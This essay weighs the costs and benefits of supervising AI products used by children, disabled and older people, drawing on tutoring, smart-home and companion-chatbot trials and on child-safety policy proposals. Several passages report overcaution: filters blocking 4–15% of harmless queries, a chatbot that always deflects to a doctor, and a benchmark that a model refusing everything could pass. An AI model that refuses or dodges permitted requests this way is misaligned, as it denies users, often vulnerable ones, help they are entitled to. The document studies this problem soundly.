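Supervision that respects a person's privacy can still make an AI product slower, more expensive or less helpful. This often affects vulnerable users most, because they have fewer alternatives. For example, a woman who can't use her hands may have to wait outside her flat until somebody approves unlocking the door. Leaving out checks also carries risks, since a confused man may lose his savings if nobody checks a payment.

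### What checking costs

The most detailed figures come from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), a British trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who were learning maths online. Some of them chatted with LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Seventeen experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced each of its messages before a pupil saw it.

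The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they later reviewed the drafts they had changed, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. That is about one error for every 720 drafts in the full set, but the review could not reveal errors in the drafts sent unchanged.

The team also estimated costs, partly from a small simulation in which tutors played the pupils. A supervised session cost about £0.86, nearly all of it for the supervisor and only £0.0037 for the AI, so a company that had to keep a supervisor could hardly offer the service free. Pupils would also wait longer, since supervised sessions lasted 5.1 minutes, against 3.9 for a tutor working alone. However, each supervising tutor could handle more pupils at once, and a session cost about 14% less than one with a tutor alone.

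The tutors looked for errors, but about 44% of their edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who had lost patience, and another 20% changed the tone. The trial had no group that used LearnLM unsupervised, so it cannot show how much these edits helped.

Software filters are much cheaper than tutors, but they block some harmless requests. The filters in *PGuard* (2026) blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of ordinary, harmless text queries on average. At 4%, a filter would wrongly block about one question a week from a child who asks 25 harmless ones. The rates rose to between 6% and 15% on tests designed to provoke wrong refusals. Children's questions about puberty or drugs may resemble those tests more than ordinary queries.

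A chatbot can also be unhelpfully vague without refusing, like the one in Meng and colleagues' study that always told a man to ask a doctor. Safety tests can miss the usefulness lost through both refusals and vague answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, includes only prompts that a model should decline or redirect, so a model that turned away every question could do well on it.

If a product becomes too tiresome, people stop using it and lose its benefits. *Efficacy of an Intelligent and Integrated Older Adult Care Model* reports a three-month trial of technology-supported home care. Quality of life improved, but only 12 of the 48 older people in the technology group followed the programme well, and nine followed it poorly. The figures do not show why, but extra approvals would give people another reason to stop.

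### What vulnerable users stand to lose

Children could lose useful teaching if supervision limits their use of AI tutors. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, an AI science tutor, with 929 pupils in English secondary schools. Pupils spent half an hour a week for four weeks either using Medly or revising in their usual way. The Medly group then averaged 13.95 out of 35, compared with 11.39 for the others. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

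Disadvantaged pupils seemed to gain about as much as the rest, so they would have as much to lose if mandatory checking priced their schools out. But nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test, with more dropouts in the comparison group. Harrison and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

Supervision can reduce disabled adults' independence. Ding, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Mainstream Smart Home Technology–Based Intervention to Enhance Functional Independence*, fitted ordinary smart-home devices for 17 people who used powered wheelchairs. An occupational therapist helped each person choose tasks, then trained them to use the devices. Participants went from needing another person's help to needing none on 95 of 127 tasks, at an average cost of $3,308 per participant. The study had no control group and relied on participants' own reports. If a relative had to approve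 each command, participants would again need another person for many of those tasks.

Lonely people probably have less to lose from supervision than companion companies suggest. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after a chat than before it, but longer trials have been disappointing. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, Replika had made no significant difference to loneliness or social health overall.

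A trial with 296 new university students had a similar result, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). For two weeks they texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI or wrote a one-sentence diary entry each day. The chatbot worked no better than the diary. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

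Neither trial focused on people who are housebound or have dementia, and these people may value a companion more. But human contact may also explain why loneliness fell in Murayama and Takase's trial, where trained operators wrote most of the robot's replies. A carer may do more good by joining the conversation than by only checking it.

### When a check is worth having

A simple formula compares the harm a check prevents with what it costs. The check is worth having when:

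**p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × B**

- **p** is the chance that an action is harmful.
- **d** is the chance that the supervisor stops a harmful action.
- **H** is the size of the harm.
- **c** is the cost of checking, including the supervisor's time and the user's wait.
- **f** is the chance that the supervisor blocks a good action.
- **B** is the benefit of a good action.

The left side is the average harm prevented per action. The right side is the cost of checking plus the average benefit lost when the supervisor blocks something useful.

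In an example with invented numbers, a father's shopping agent makes one harmful purchase in 1,000, with an average loss of €500. His daughter checks every purchase and stops half of the harmful ones. Each check costs €0.10 of her time, and she wrongly blocks 2% of good purchases, each worth €2 to him.

Her check prevents 0.001 × 0.5 × €500 = €0.25 of harm per purchase. It costs €0.10 + 0.999 × 0.02 × €2, or about €0.14, so it is worth having. If she grows tired of harmless requests and stops only a fifth of the harmful purchases, the check prevents just €0.10 of harm per purchase, which is less than it costs.

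With these numbers, she has to stop at least 28% of harmful purchases. In the experiments on approving agents' actions, Anthropic's testers fell well short of that, while Yan's participants did better. The €0.10 is also plausible, since the supervisor's time in the tutoring trial cost about 11p per turn of the conversation.

A user's vulnerability can make checking either more or less worthwhile. If the father has dementia and one purchase in 100 is harmful, each check prevents €2.50 of harm, and even a tired daughter should keep doing it. For a woman with a physical disability who has sound judgement and relies on her agent for nearly everything, a good action might be worth €20. The cost of each check would then rise to about €0.50, twice the gain, so a law that required the same check for both people would leave her worse off.

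### What the formula leaves out

Loss of dignity has no obvious measure. Evaluators could count the humiliation of asking permission among the drawbacks of checking, but only the supervised person can say how severe it is, and people rarely ask them.

The formula also adds up losses without showing who bears them. A company that makes a mother approve her son's requests saves on staff and may avoid a lawsuit, while she loses an hour a week and, unlike Google and Eedi's tutors, isn't paid for it. The total could be positive even though she is worse off.

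Harm that builds up slowly can pass every individual check. One evening with a companion chatbot does almost no damage, so under the formula it isn't worth checking, and neither is the next. Yet *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that in a year-long survey of 2,000 adults, even small increases in chatbot use were associated with more loneliness. Surveys cannot rule out that people use chatbots more because their lives are getting worse. Still, a monthly review of changes in how someone spends their time would be more likely to catch gradual harm than reading single messages.

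Some harms, such as a child's death, cannot sensibly be given a price, because any sum large enough to seem decent would justify almost any check, even one that hardly ever works. It makes more sense to ask which use of a supervisor's time would prevent the most deaths. An hour spent answering suicide alerts would probably prevent more deaths than an hour spent reading homework.

### Checking everything, checking a few things or changing the defaults

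Three approaches can be compared using the same invented numbers, over 1,000 purchases that would cause €500 of harm if nobody intervened. In the selective approach, software picks out the 50 most serious or irreversible purchases, which include the harmful one 80% of the time. The daughter spends five times as long on each of these and catches half of the harm she sees. The safer-defaults approach uses fixed limits, which prevent 40% of the harm but also block 4% of good purchases.

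| Approach | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Benefits lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything, alert supervisor | €250 | €100 | €40 | €110 |
| Check everything, tired supervisor | €100 | €100 | €40 | −€40 |
| Check the 50 most serious | €200 | €25 | €2 | €173 |
| Safer defaults, no checks | €200 | €0 | €80 | €120 |
| Safer defaults and the 50 checks | €320 | €25 | €82 | €213 |

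Checking everything prevents more harm than selective checks only while the daughter stays alert, and it takes four times as much work from her. Adding safer defaults to the selective checks gives the best result here, but only because the defaults block few good purchases. If they blocked more than 6% of good purchases, the household would do better with the selective checks alone.

Two studies of older people suggest that selective supervision can be light. In *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025), researchers put motion, door and sleep sensors in the homes of older Australians. Care staff aimed to check the trends every working day and contacted anyone whose routine was unusual for two days running. Their incomplete logs show 284 decisions to make contact across 73 people.

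After six months, the monitored group had a slightly better quality of life than a randomly assigned comparison group. The difference was no longer significant after a year, and monitoring did not measurably affect depression or the ability to manage everyday tasks. The pandemic disrupted the second half of the trial, so the difference may have faded for reasons that had little to do with the sensors.

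*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (Jang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a South Korean programme that gave 100 older people a smart speaker that asked simple questions every day. By default, the speaker alerted health-centre staff only after three days without an answer. The delay spares staff many needless calls but is far too slow for a fall. Users could shout "Help me" in an emergency, but all three activations in six months were false alarms.

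Participants used the speaker on a median of 184 out of 214 days, so light supervision doesn't necessarily stop people from using a device. Their depression and anxiety fell, but without a control group nobody can tell whether the speaker was the cause. Carers' overall burden did not fall significantly, but they felt less strongly that they were the only person providing support.

The best evidence for safer defaults comes from a trial with 839 Turkish high-school students, which *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises. Students who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group in an exam without AI. Those whose version withheld direct answers scored 0.01 below the control group. Changing the instructions removed nearly all the harm, without a tutor reading any messages. But *On-Premises Multi-Course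 RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns that avoiding a loss does not mean that students learned more.

Better design can also improve learning, at least for adults. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses raised learning by 0.32 standard deviations. An instructor designs the tool once for a whole class, while a supervisor has to check each student's messages.

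Defaults fail when the model does not follow them. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios in KORA, a child-safety benchmark. Newer models do better. The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD*, an opinion piece against banning children from AI, reports that GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 37% and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but even 71% would leave too many failures for a parent to rely on defaults alone when a child is in danger.

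### ITIF's case for optional tools

ITIF argues that lawmakers should give parents better tools and address specific dangers instead of banning chatbots for minors or checking everyone's age. A ban removes the need to check individual uses, but it blocks every good use along with the harmful ones. Age checks also reduce adults' privacy.

Its main proposal is a "child flag" that a parent could switch on when setting up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and, if it is on, block that content. ITIF also wants controls over time, privacy, rewards and flattery, and supports rules that make chatbots refer suicidal users to crisis services. It opposes time limits set by government. It also opposes broad duties of care, because it expects companies to block helpful material on mental health or sexuality for fear of being sued.

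ITIF's most persuasive argument against bans is that much of rural America is short of mental-health professionals and that a chatbot is available at night, when a teenager may have nobody else to talk to. Bans may also protect fewer children than they appear to. CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* warns that restrictions could push children towards foreign services or models they run on their own computers, which may have the weakest safeguards.

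The main objection is that optional tools do not reach the families who need them most. A parent has to know that the flag exists, switch it on and keep it on, and very few parents have linked accounts where companies offer that option. Parents who haven't may be working nights, unable to read the settings or a danger to the child themselves. ITIF concedes that some parents do not have their children's best interests in mind. It uses this to argue against collecting chat logs, but it is equally a problem for a flag that depends on a parent.

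The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes strict default settings for teenagers without a family account. These settings protect teenagers whose parents do nothing, but also give them the most restricted product. A girl whose father ignores the settings may need help with chemistry more than her classmates do. The strict settings should therefore block sexual role play and advice on self-harm but allow schoolwork and ordinary health questions.

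ITIF is closer to this position than its emphasis on parents suggests. It praises a revised Senate bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, under which users would state their age and minors' accounts would have protective settings. The bill would miss children who claim to be adults, but ITIF seems willing to accept this to spare adults an age check. For children who give their real age but have no parent linked to their account, companies could publish how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers and how often it refuses harmless questions.
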